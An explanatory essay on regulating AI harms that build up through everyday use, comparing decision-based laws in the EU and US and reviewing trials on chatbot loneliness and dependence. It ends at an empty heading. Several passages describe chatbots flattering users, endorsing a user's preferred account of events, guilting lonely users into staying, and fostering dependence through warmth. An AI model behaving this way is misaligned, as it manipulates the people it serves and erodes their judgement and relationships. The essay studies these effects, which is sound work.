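# Regulating AI Harms That Build Up Through Ordinary Use

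## What is a diffuse AI harm, and how does it differ from a harmful decision?

Artificial intelligence can harm a person in a single act, as when a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan. It may also harm people gradually, over months of ordinary use in which nothing visibly goes wrong. Someone may come to depend on a chatbot, lose a skill they no longer practice, or settle into a false belief that the software keeps confirming. The news and search results that everyone shares may also change. Much AI law addresses harm from single acts. The regulation of gradual harm is newer and takes much of its vocabulary from the study of pollution and drugs.

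A lawsuit in California shows what the single act looks like. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use hiring software from the firm Workday, and that every one turned him down. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a summary of the discrimination case he filed in 2023, reports that some of the rejections came outside business hours or within an hour of the application. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed, reasoning that the number and timing of the rejections made it plausible that the software was rejecting him automatically for something other than his qualifications. Nobody has proved this yet, and Workday denies the claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, the company asked the court to break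 up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim.

Suppose a woman consults a chatbot every day for a year. In January she asks it about a rash, a contract and a quarrel with her sister, and checks each answer by looking it up elsewhere or calling a friend. By December she has stopped checking, and she cannot say when she stopped.

Mobley's rejections have dates, and he knew about each one when it arrived. Applicants often don't know that software played a part, which experts quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) give as one reason so few have sued. There is also a record to contest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), describes a Workday tool that compares the skills in a job posting with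 those in an application and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If an applicant meets every requirement in the posting and the tool returns "low", anyone can see the error by comparing the two documents.

Bias of the kind Mobley alleges rarely shows in one rejection. It shows in rejection rates, which can be calculated because individual rejections can be counted. This is roughly why the court let the age claim go forward for a whole group. One body of evidence can settle, for all applicants over forty, whether the software disadvantages them.

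The chatbot user has nothing comparable. She may not think anything has happened to her, and she might call the chatbot a great help, perhaps correctly. Her chat history runs to hundreds of pages, but it doesn't record the calls she didn't make to friends. Every answer in it may be right. *The missing discipline in AI*, a call for more behavioural science in the field, points out that risks to people's judgement, motivation and help-seeking can emerge from systems that give accurate information and work as intended.

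She lacks a *decision point*, an identifiable moment at which a system's output settles or shapes an outcome for a person. *Diffuse harm* is harm spread over many uses, people or months, with no single event that accounts for it. It may be small or large.

### Three ways it arises

The most familiar way for a diffuse harm to build up is through repeated exchanges with one user. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no content rule. Across sessions, though, the assistant may keep endorsing the same account of events and learn which explanations the person likes. Any harm would therefore lie in the direction of the whole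 exchange.

The harm from repeated exchanges can differ from the sum of their individual errors, because the exchanges affect one another. A claim can gain credibility through repetition, advice carries more weight once the user trusts the adviser, and details that a user shared separately can reveal a lot when combined. Order also matters, since a later reply can undo an earlier mistake. These effects make it difficult to intervene at the right moment. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on chatbots as mental health support, argues that by the time a user triggers a crisis warning, the system may already have deepened their reliance on it or displaced other support. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) puts the timescale for companion chatbots, which can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user, at weeks and months.

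Small effects can also add up over many users, even if no one person changes much. Suppose that a chatbot's flattery leads one user in ten thousand to drop a medical treatment. Among 100 million users, that is 10,000 people. Hardly any of them could show that the chatbot was responsible, because almost everyone else who used it was fine. The rate is invented, but the number of users is realistic. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) from the Virginia Division of Legislative Services cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, describes this kind of case, in which design features that are individually minor, lawful and commercially sensible may still shift a population's behaviour when millions of people encounter them for years.

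The remaining way these harms can reach people is through conditions that everybody shares. If enough people learn about the economy from the same few systems, and those systems present a contested question as settled, public debate changes even for people who have never used a chatbot. Kommerskollegium considers this the main societal worry about language models, because they give broadly similar answers to everyone, whereas the recommender systems behind social media feeds split their audiences. That contrast looks too sharp because, as Li and colleagues point out, an assistant with memory switched on can tailor its answers to one person across sessions, so the same product could in principle have both effects. The size of these effects is a separate question, and Kommerskollegium concedes that researchers still dispute the size of the best-known example, filter bubbles.

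### Whose interests are at stake

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) sorts AI harms by who suffers them. She defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. If a facial recognition system works badly on dark skin and the police stop the wrong man because of it, he suffers *individual harm*. The people of colour whom the system scans suffer *collective harm*, which is the sum of their individual harms. Everyone, regardless of skin colour or whether the system scans them, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. A setback to that interest is *societal harm*, which is not just the sum of individual harms.

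This typology is independent of the distinction between harmful decisions and diffuse harms. A societal harm can come from many separate decisions, as in Smuha's own example and in Mobley's case, where the interest in fair access to work belongs to far more people than the applicants. A diffuse harm may also not be societal, as when one man's use of a companion chatbot slowly crowds out his friends.

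Still, the features Smuha attributes to societal harm fit diffuse harm rather well. Diffuse harm tends to appear late, and it comes more from widespread or repeated practice than from a single occurrence. Many organisations contribute to it, so none feels responsible. Smuha also names three reasons why individuals seldom challenge such practices, all of which could apply to the woman with the chatbot. They may not know about the harm or be able to prove its cause (the knowledge gap problem). The harm to each of them may be too slight to make a challenge worthwhile (the threshold problem). Or they may have consented in return for a personal benefit, which does nothing for the other people the practice affects (the egocentrism problem).

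### Why it is hard to see

Li and colleagues give three reasons why harms of this kind attract less attention than catastrophes. One is *salience*. People can share a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves nothing similar to share. A reviewer who reads one supportive reply will probably approve it.

*Attribution* is harder still. If a man grows lonelier during a year of using a companion chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed to his loneliness, or he may have turned to it because he was already lonely, or both. Knowing the order of events is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

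Slow harm is also harder to measure. A test of outputs has a clear target, such as whether the model gives instructions for a weapon. To test for slow harm, evaluators have to decide which outcome to measure, over what period and against what baseline. An average across all users may hide a small group who are doing badly.

From this, Li and colleagues conclude that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use, because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. In practice, it warns against inferring that a system is safe to use every day for years because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable. The warning seems right, and it applies to any product whose makers test it one answer at a time. The argument explains why a real harm might go unnoticed, but it gives no evidence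 that a given product causes one, since a harmless product would also have no recorded harms. Li and colleagues accept this, and describe their mechanisms as things to investigate.

### Terms from the study of pollution

People who study slow physical harms have terms for this situation. A *hazard* is anything capable of causing harm, such as lead in paint. In a chatbot, it might be *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A hazard causes harm only when someone comes into contact with it. This contact is called *exposure*, and it can be described by its amount, duration, purpose and setting. *Dose* is the amount of exposure a person receives. For air pollution, a simple measure of dose is the concentration multiplied by the time spent breathing it. *Latency* is the delay between exposure and effect.

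Dose is the hardest term to apply to AI use. An hour spent fixing a spreadsheet with a chatbot and an hour spent asking it whether one's husband is lying are equal doses if measured by time, but presumably differ by every other measure. Šucha (2026) therefore proposes five dimensions in *The silent accumulation*: how often a person uses AI systems, for how long, how actively those systems shape the person's thinking, how many different systems are involved, and at what age the exposure happens.

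Šucha also distinguishes three ways in which exposures might combine. In additive accumulation, the total effect is the sum of the parts. In synergistic accumulation, the parts amplify one another, so that a personalised feed and an AI companion have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects. In threshold accumulation, almost nothing happens until exposure passes a critical level. The distinction matters for research because, if the threshold model is correct, a careful study of light users will correctly find no harm to them, but that result won't show whether heavy users are harmed. Šucha offers the long-run effects on whole populations as hypotheses and lists results that would count against them.

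Exposure to AI can be personal or ambient, a distinction that *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows from research on air quality, which separates the pollution in a city's air from the amount a given resident inhales. *Personal exposure* is a person's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot for health advice. *Ambient exposure* comes from surroundings that users and non-users share, such as the ranking of search results, the sorting of patients in an emergency department and the handling of insurance claims. In a US survey of 1,163 adults analysed in the paper, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. The other 43% may still be exposed to AI through their surroundings.

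The two kinds of exposure affect each other, because what one person does with a system can change what an algorithm shows to their friends. Unlike exposure to smoke, ambient exposure to AI can change for millions of people, wherever they live, through a single model update. Ambient exposure also includes more than diffuse harm. For example, it includes an insurer's algorithm turning down a claim, which is a specific decision with a date and a letter.

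### Where the comparison with pollution fails

Many people benefit from using AI, whereas nobody benefits from inhaling soot. Parikh and colleagues say that exposure to AI may help, harm or do both, depending on the context. They suspect that the *dose-response relationship*, meaning how the size or likelihood of an effect changes with the amount of exposure, does not run in one direction, and that moderate use might do good while extreme use does harm. Lead in children's blood, by contrast, has no safe level, and less is always better. People who use little AI may miss its benefits, and Parikh and colleagues count exclusion from useful tools as a health concern too. In the same survey, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

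People also choose to use a chatbot, argue with it and stop using it, so, as Šucha acknowledges, they are unlike the passive victims of a contaminated water supply. A change in someone's beliefs or habits is also not in itself an injury. Good advice changes beliefs, and a person who stops double-checking a reliable source may have learned that it is reliable. Whether the woman with the chatbot has been harmed depends on facts missing from her story, such as how often the chatbot is wrong and whether she misses her friends. Hours of use alone are weak evidence of harm. According to Li and colleagues, assessors have to specify the adverse outcome first and then determine whether the pattern of use makes it more likely.

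Diffuse harms differ from sudden catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to help engineer a pathogen. Catastrophic misuse has a culprit and an event, and developers can try to prevent it by testing models before release and having them refuse dangerous requests. A filter that blocks weapon instructions does not address a diffuse harm, such as a user no longer calling her friends.

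Regulators have three main instruments to consider for slow harm. *Post-market surveillance* means systematically collecting and analyzing safety evidence after a product is in use, as drug companies already have to do. A *usage-pattern duty* requires a company to act when a specified pattern of use appears, such as a very long session or signs of dependence. A *provider monitoring obligation* requires the provider (the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market) to look for specified risks in how its own service is used.

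## Why do rules built around decisions miss these harms?

The best-known AI laws in Europe and the United States are mostly *decision-centric rules*. Their duties apply only when a system makes or materially influences a specified kind of decision about a person, such as whether to hire or lend to them. These rules fit a complaint like Derek Mobley's against Workday, but they offer almost nothing to the woman who gradually stopped checking her chatbot's answers, because her harm did not come from a decision of that kind.

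### The triggers

The oldest of these rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The standard example is an online credit application refused with no human involved. The right has exceptions, including one for explicit consent.

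The word "solely" seemed to give companies an easy way to avoid the rule by splitting the work between a machine and a person. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it calculated her score, arguing that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation, since the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. The ruling extends responsibility from the lender to the scorer, but it still applies only where a lender approves or refuses someone.

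The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems intended for a use listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Most of the listed uses involve a decision about an individual, such as marking exams, screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. A few do not, such as controlling the safety of a power supply or trying to influence how people vote.

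Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A tool that only puts CVs into a standard format could qualify because that is a narrow procedural task, but a tool that profiles the applicants could not.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is narrower. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, software meets that test only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a conclusion reached by other means. Employers who use such software must have it independently audited for bias every year and notify candidates.

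California's rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply when a business uses a system to "substantially replace" human judgement in providing or denying financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. A human reviewer takes the system out of the rules only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

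In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, including its test for which systems are covered, before ever enforcing it. The Act would have applied to any system that was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", and would have required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A federal court had blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the new law drops the duty of care and the requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments, and relies mainly on disclosure. It starts on January 1, 2027, though another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), says a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

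Colorado's new standard requires a system's output to "materially influence" a consequential decision, meaning that it must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes this as a higher bar than the old one, which covered any system that assisted with a decision and could alter it. The new bar is lower than California's in one respect because, as Byte Back (2026) points out, it applies whether or not a human is involved.

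Regulators and businesses are still arguing over what counts as material influence. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked the public how to apply the phrase. In October, Crenshaw objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state's draft presumed material influence too readily, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). Both sides assume that there is a decision to influence.

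### Why legislators chose decisions

A decision gives the law someone to hold responsible, someone to protect and something to put right. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) attaches several duties to decisions. If a landlord uses a scoring tool and turns down a tenant, the landlord has thirty days to describe the decision and the software's part in it. The tenant can then ask how to correct false data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the application. The landlord must also keep records for three years from the date of the decision, and neither this period nor the thirty days begins without a decision.

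Focusing on decisions also let regulators treat predictive systems as one category. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) observes that these systems all serve as tools for making decisions. A model that scores borrowers raises much the same concerns about fairness and transparency as one that scores tenants, so legislators could write one set of rules for both, drawing on established ideas of due process and non-discrimination. Evaluators could also test these models against known outcomes, because developers train each one for a defined task.

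People use the same chatbot to write children's stories, draft legal documents and fix code, and each use carries different risks. Wang and Barocas argue that rules for all such models tend to rely on technical properties, such as the amount of computing power used in training, which are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of harm. They recommend regulating applications and their impacts instead. Their argument is a good reason not to respond to diffuse harm by deleting the word "decision" from existing rules and applying the same duties to every chatbot. Most chatbot conversations are harmless, and requiring a notice after each unhelpful answer would not protect anyone.

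### The chatbot user under each rule

The chatbot user's year would not trigger any of these rules.

| Rule | What triggers it | Why her year falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The chatbot answers questions, and she decides what to do |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | A system intended for a listed use | The provider offers a general assistant, and personal advice of this kind is not a listed use |
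| New York City, Local Law 144 | A tool that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion | She is not applying for a job or a promotion |
| California's rules | A business decision in a listed field without human involvement | No business is deciding anything about her |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (never took effect) | A system that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Nobody is granting or refusing her anything |
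| Colorado's 2026 Act | An output that materially influences a consequential decision | Again, there is no such decision, and the Act has an exclusion for general chatbots |

Even her most serious exchange wouldn't qualify. If the chatbot persuades her not to see a doctor about a rash that turns out to be a melanoma, the decision has grave consequences, but she made it herself, and these laws regulate the decisions that organisations make about people. The SCHUFA ruling wouldn't cover her decision either. Although she arguably "draws strongly" on the chatbot's answers, as a lender does on a score, the court was concerned with a third party deciding whether to deal with someone.

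The gap in Colorado's Act is deliberate. Under the Colorado General Assembly's definitions, software that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language is not automated decision-making technology if it is not marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions and has an acceptable use policy that prohibits such use. The Act also excludes advertising, search, product recommendations and content moderation from its definition of a consequential decision, though these are among the main channels of ambient exposure. The state dealt with chatbots in a separate Chatbot Safety Act, which the governor signed on May 29 (Colorado Department of Law, 2026).

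Decision-centric rules also fit these harms poorly in a less obvious way, because several of them relax or no longer apply when a competent person is in charge, on the theory that the person will catch the machine's mistakes. If California's three conditions applied to the chatbot user's own life, she would meet them in January, when she understands the answers, compares them with other information and can ignore them. By December she no longer compares them with anything. Using the chatbot has worn away the safeguard, and no rule requires anyone to notice, because she is not a business making decisions about somebody else.

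The same thing could happen at work, with a system the rules do cover. A loan officer who follows a scoring tool for ten years may lose the ability to assess a borrower without it. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Colorado requires human reviewers not to default to that output. Both provisions protect the borrower from a bad decision, but neither law offers the officer a remedy for the harm of losing a skill.

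### The European Commission's first review

Legislators expected the AI Act's lists to go out of date, and the Act requires the European Commission to review them every year. The Commission published its first review, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), in May.

On its own, the Commission can add a use to Annex III only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The review did not cover those areas, and the Commission does not have to review them until August 2, 2028. Changing Article 5, which lists prohibited practices, requires new legislation.

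Self-help therapy chatbots offer emotional guidance, but their makers present them as wellbeing tools, not medical devices. One member state asked whether they should count as high-risk, and respondents to a public consultation repeatedly raised AI companions and mental health chatbots. The European Commission replied that a chatbot meeting the definition of a medical device already faces strict controls, and that the most harmful of the others might fall under the prohibitions in Article 5. It conceded that most of the remaining chatbots fit none of the uses in Annex III. The main exception is a chatbot with emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data such as a voice or a face. A companion that detects despair in a typed message would therefore not fall under Annex III on that ground.

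The Commission proposed no change for these chatbots. It will first see how the existing provisions work while monitoring the chatbots and gathering evidence. If the evidence shows serious harm, the Commission may not be able to act alone, since none of the eight areas is about mental health or companionship.

It had reasonable grounds for waiting. The prohibitions had applied only since February 2025, authorities could not yet enforce them, and the high-risk duties had not begun to apply. Many member states saw no need for amendments, citing the same lack of experience.

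The Commission's method of gathering evidence is a bigger problem for slow harms. It relied mainly on a database of AI incidents, compiled mostly from media reports and run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The Commission sorted 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, excluded those that described only hypothetical risks, and examined about 30% in detail. It acknowledges that the database is incomplete and its summaries are brief. But the chatbot user would not appear in the database even if the summaries were better, because nothing has happened to her that a newspaper would report.

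The absence of incidents then counts as a reason not to act. The European Commission concluded that most AI systems people use to teach themselves do not pose a risk comparable to those on the list, noting that there was little empirical evidence of high risk and that it had found no incidents. The Commission may be right about the risk, but a system that left its users less able to learn without it would probably produce no incidents to find.

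The incidents did include harm to the shared information environment, because deepfakes are conspicuous. A significant number involved political disinformation campaigns. These incidents relate to the area of democratic processes, but the European Commission found that they did not clearly match a listed use. It promised guidelines clarifying whether some of them involve systems that count as intended to influence votes. That might cover a disinformation campaign, but would hardly cover an assistant that nudges millions of voters in one direction without anyone intending it.

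The Commission identified a potential gap in the prohibitions in only one field, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators closed that gap in July through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also known as Regulation 2026/1744. A fake nude image has an identifiable victim and is obviously wrong, so recognising the harm doesn't take a year of data, as it might with a therapy chatbot.

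The same regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. Those for the uses in Annex III moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I now begin on August 2, 2028. The new bans on sexual material have applied since December 2, 2026, which was also the deadline for providers of older generative systems to start marking their output as artificial. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its preamble that technical standards and national supervision were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. So even if the Commission classified therapy chatbots as high-risk tomorrow, their providers would have about a year before the main duties applied. Until a system counts as high-risk, the Act's duties to monitor it after sale and report serious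 incidents don't apply to its provider either.

### Other provisions that might fill the gap

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that Annex III was never meant to be the Act's only protection. Article 5 prohibits manipulation in any setting, and Article 50 requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The Commission relies on both in its answer about therapy chatbots.

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It suits slow harms because the distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, and because the Act's preamble recognises harms that may be "accumulated over time". The ban could plausibly reach a company whose companion app is designed to make lonely users feel guilty whenever they try to log off, even if months pass before some of them have spent their savings on it.

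The ban on manipulation is much less likely to cover the chatbot user. Even this ban depends on a decision, because the technique has to impair her ability to make an informed decision and cause her to make one she would not otherwise have made. Her chatbot may have used no such technique. It may simply have been helpful, or it may have flattered her because its training rewarded answers that users liked, and it is debatable whether that counts as purposeful.

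A companion provision, Article 5(1)(b), doesn't mention decisions, but it protects only people whose vulnerability comes from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It would therefore cover a lonely child more easily than a lonely adult outside those groups.

Both provisions also require *significant harm*, which the system has caused or is reasonably likely to cause. If a million people each lose a little confidence in their own judgement, perhaps no individual loss meets that threshold. The Act does refer to harm to groups, so a regulator could try to add the losses together, but it would still need to show what caused them. The European Commission, discussing AI-assisted fraud, says these prohibitions require a plausible causal link between the harm and the use of the system. Showing that link is fairly easy when a pensioner wires money to a scammer who used AI to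 impersonate a grandson, but far harder when someone who uses a chatbot grows more isolated over a year.

The Commission concluded that the two provisions did not cover sexual deepfakes because the systems that make them do not manipulate victims into harmful behaviour. By that reasoning, the provisions may also not protect someone who has lost a skill or absorbed a false belief but has not yet done anything harmful as a result. Regulators have had little time to test any reading of the provisions, since the enforcement rules date only from August 2, 2026.

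Article 50 does apply to general chatbots. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The woman has known since January that she is talking to an AI. Disclosure may help someone who mistakes a companion for a human, but it does little for someone who knows it is a machine and relies on it too much. The European Commission claims only that disclosure may mitigate some risks of therapy chatbots to a certain extent.

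Other parts of EU law are more promising than either article for addressing diffuse harm. Consumer protection law can restrict some addictive design, and the duties on large platforms and on the most capable general-purpose models concern risks to society as well as individual decisions.

### Why a wider trigger may not be enough

If legislators did add a ninth area to Annex III, for companionship and personal advice, providers would have to assess and reduce the risks of their chatbots before selling them. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the legal scholar Kaminski gives reasons to expect this to help less than one might hope. She describes *risk regulation* as an attempt to measure and reduce a technology's dangers while largely accepting that people will use it. It works best on problems that regulators can quantify.

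A regulator can set a limit for a toxic chemical and check whether a factory exceeds it. Kaminski contrasts this with a duty to make an AI system fair, which requires someone to choose among rival ideas of fairness before measuring anything. In practice, harms that can be quantified tend to take precedence, and the others can be overlooked. The experts who choose the measures may also be making a policy decision that appears to be a technical one.

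Unhealthy dependence on a chatbot presents the same difficulty. A provider can count hours of use, but somebody has to decide when reliance becomes excessive, and the provider has an incentive to set that threshold high. An assessment that covers both leaks of personal data and loss of independent judgement will probably report much more about the leaks.

In 2023, Kaminski warned of "cliff effects" in a draft of the AI Act between systems that are banned, systems that need a risk assessment and systems that go unregulated. The divisions are less stark in the final Act, because it has the disclosure duty and separate obligations for general-purpose models. Therapy chatbots are still close to such a cliff, with a possible ban on one side and little more than a disclosure duty on the other.

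Her argument also doesn't show that risk regulation is the wrong kind of law for diffuse harm. She notes that lawyers often classify a harm as a risk because its causes are tangled or because it appears long after the conduct that produced it, and both descriptions fit diffuse harm. Some risk regulation is also qualitative, so an assessor could interview heavy users instead of waiting for a validated scale. Her criticism is most persuasive against laws that require an assessment but let the company decide what counts as harm.

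Kaminski's other main objection is that risk regulation usually does not compensate people when prevention fails. Even people harmed by a decision cannot sue under Colorado's new law, which the attorney general enforces. Kaminski adds that lawsuits also reveal harms regulators did not anticipate, and that without them the rules can stop adapting.

A right to sue would help the woman with the chatbot only if she knew she had been harmed and could say what had harmed her. A court would want to know what effect a year of such use typically has on people, and whether it had that effect on her.

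## What is known about harm that builds up through ordinary AI use?

Research has not firmly established what a year of chatbot use typically does to people. The main randomised trials on loneliness, dependence and judgement, which assign participants to treatments by chance, have lasted about four weeks or less. One team has followed users of a companion chatbot for about a year, but did not control who used it or how much. Most effects in these studies are small. Several studies found none, and a few found benefits.

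Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in a group differ. If someone lonelier than 50% of a group became less lonely by 0.1 standard deviations, they would then be lonelier than about 46% of it. Their friends would not notice a change that small, but it could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

### Loneliness and emotional dependence

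In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, report a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The trial does not answer the common question of whether heavy chatbot use makes users lonely.

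These assignments made little difference. For the same amount of use, people who talked to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier, but also less dependent, than people who chose their own. The largest of these effects was 0.11 points, for dependence, on a 1-to-5 scale. These comparisons are harder to interpret than they seem because they adjust for time spent with the chatbot, which the voices themselves increased.

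Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But they chose how much to use it. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose month went badly may have used the chatbot more because of it. The range of use was also narrow. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

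Across the whole trial, people became a little less lonely and also socialised a little less. Every participant had a chatbot, so it is unclear whether the chatbot caused either change or whether, as the researchers suggest, the holidays or the season did. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial.

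In that companion paper, OpenAI also studied ordinary customers by running automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for emotional signs, such as expressions of affection or requests for support. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most showed these signs rarely or never, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over the three months analyzed, emotional use stayed level or declined for most people and rose for a few. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives was responsible. Their analysis shows why an average over all users is a poor guide to dependence, since any problem is likely to be concentrated in a small minority.

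#### Warmer models

A stronger experiment varied the chatbot's behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 to make five versions, which acted anywhere from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 89% finished.

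Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones increased people's sadness when conversations ended by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their wish for future AI companionship by about the same amount. But participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session and only 4 points more by the twentieth. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate that warm models produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

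The trial varied the model's warmth as the dose and held hours of use roughly constant. Attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting and was lower at the warmest, which some participants seem to have found off-putting. This fits Parikh and colleagues' suspicion that the dose-response relationship for AI would not run in one direction. Moderate warmth is hardly a safe range for dependence, though, since attachment was highest there. The typical model released in 2025 was a little cooler than the peak, so making it friendlier would probably have increased attachment.

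The trial found attachment but almost no harm. After four weeks, the warm models had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social ties. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But in a comparison that was not randomised, they were no worse off than people who had used the AI only once, so the gap may reflect a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from discussing emotional topics.

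#### Taking the chatbot away

These studies don't quite cover ordinary use, because the researchers decided what people talked about or how the model behaved. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead paid existing ChatGPT users to stop. They randomly assigned 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the main services. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

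Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person, with no sign that they worked less. Some described asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked the AI. This is the reverse of what happened to the woman who stopped calling her friends, and it suggests that a chatbot can reduce people's contact with others even when they don't use it for company.

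The effect was larger among people with older accounts, but was unrelated to how much time they spent on ChatGPT each day. This pattern could reflect a harm that builds up slowly, or a difference between people who signed up early and people who signed up late. It also gives regulators some reason to doubt that daily minutes are the right measure of exposure.

This is only one trial, and not a robust one. About 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, against 14% of the two-week group, although Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar estimates. Participants knew what they had given up and reported their own loneliness. They had also agreed in advance to quit for $40 a week, which the most attached users might refuse to do. There was no effect on mood or general well-being. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference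 in loneliness was still there, at 0.16 standard deviations. The trial ran from May to July 2026 and, unlike most of this research, tested what people were using at the time, so the effect can't be attributed to a particular model.

#### A year with a companion

The longest follow-up concerns Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 of its users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Early use did not predict well-being a year later, after the researchers adjusted for users' initial well-being and how they later used the app. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, is therefore true only in a particular sense.

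They found an indirect link. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those using it intensively by then had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. But the second survey measured intensive use, well-being and time with others at the same time, so the study can't show which came first. People may have become unhappy and withdrawn from their friends before turning to the app. Like the deactivation trial, the study fits the idea that AI displaces human company. Its results also leave out nearly two thirds of the original group.

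#### Relief

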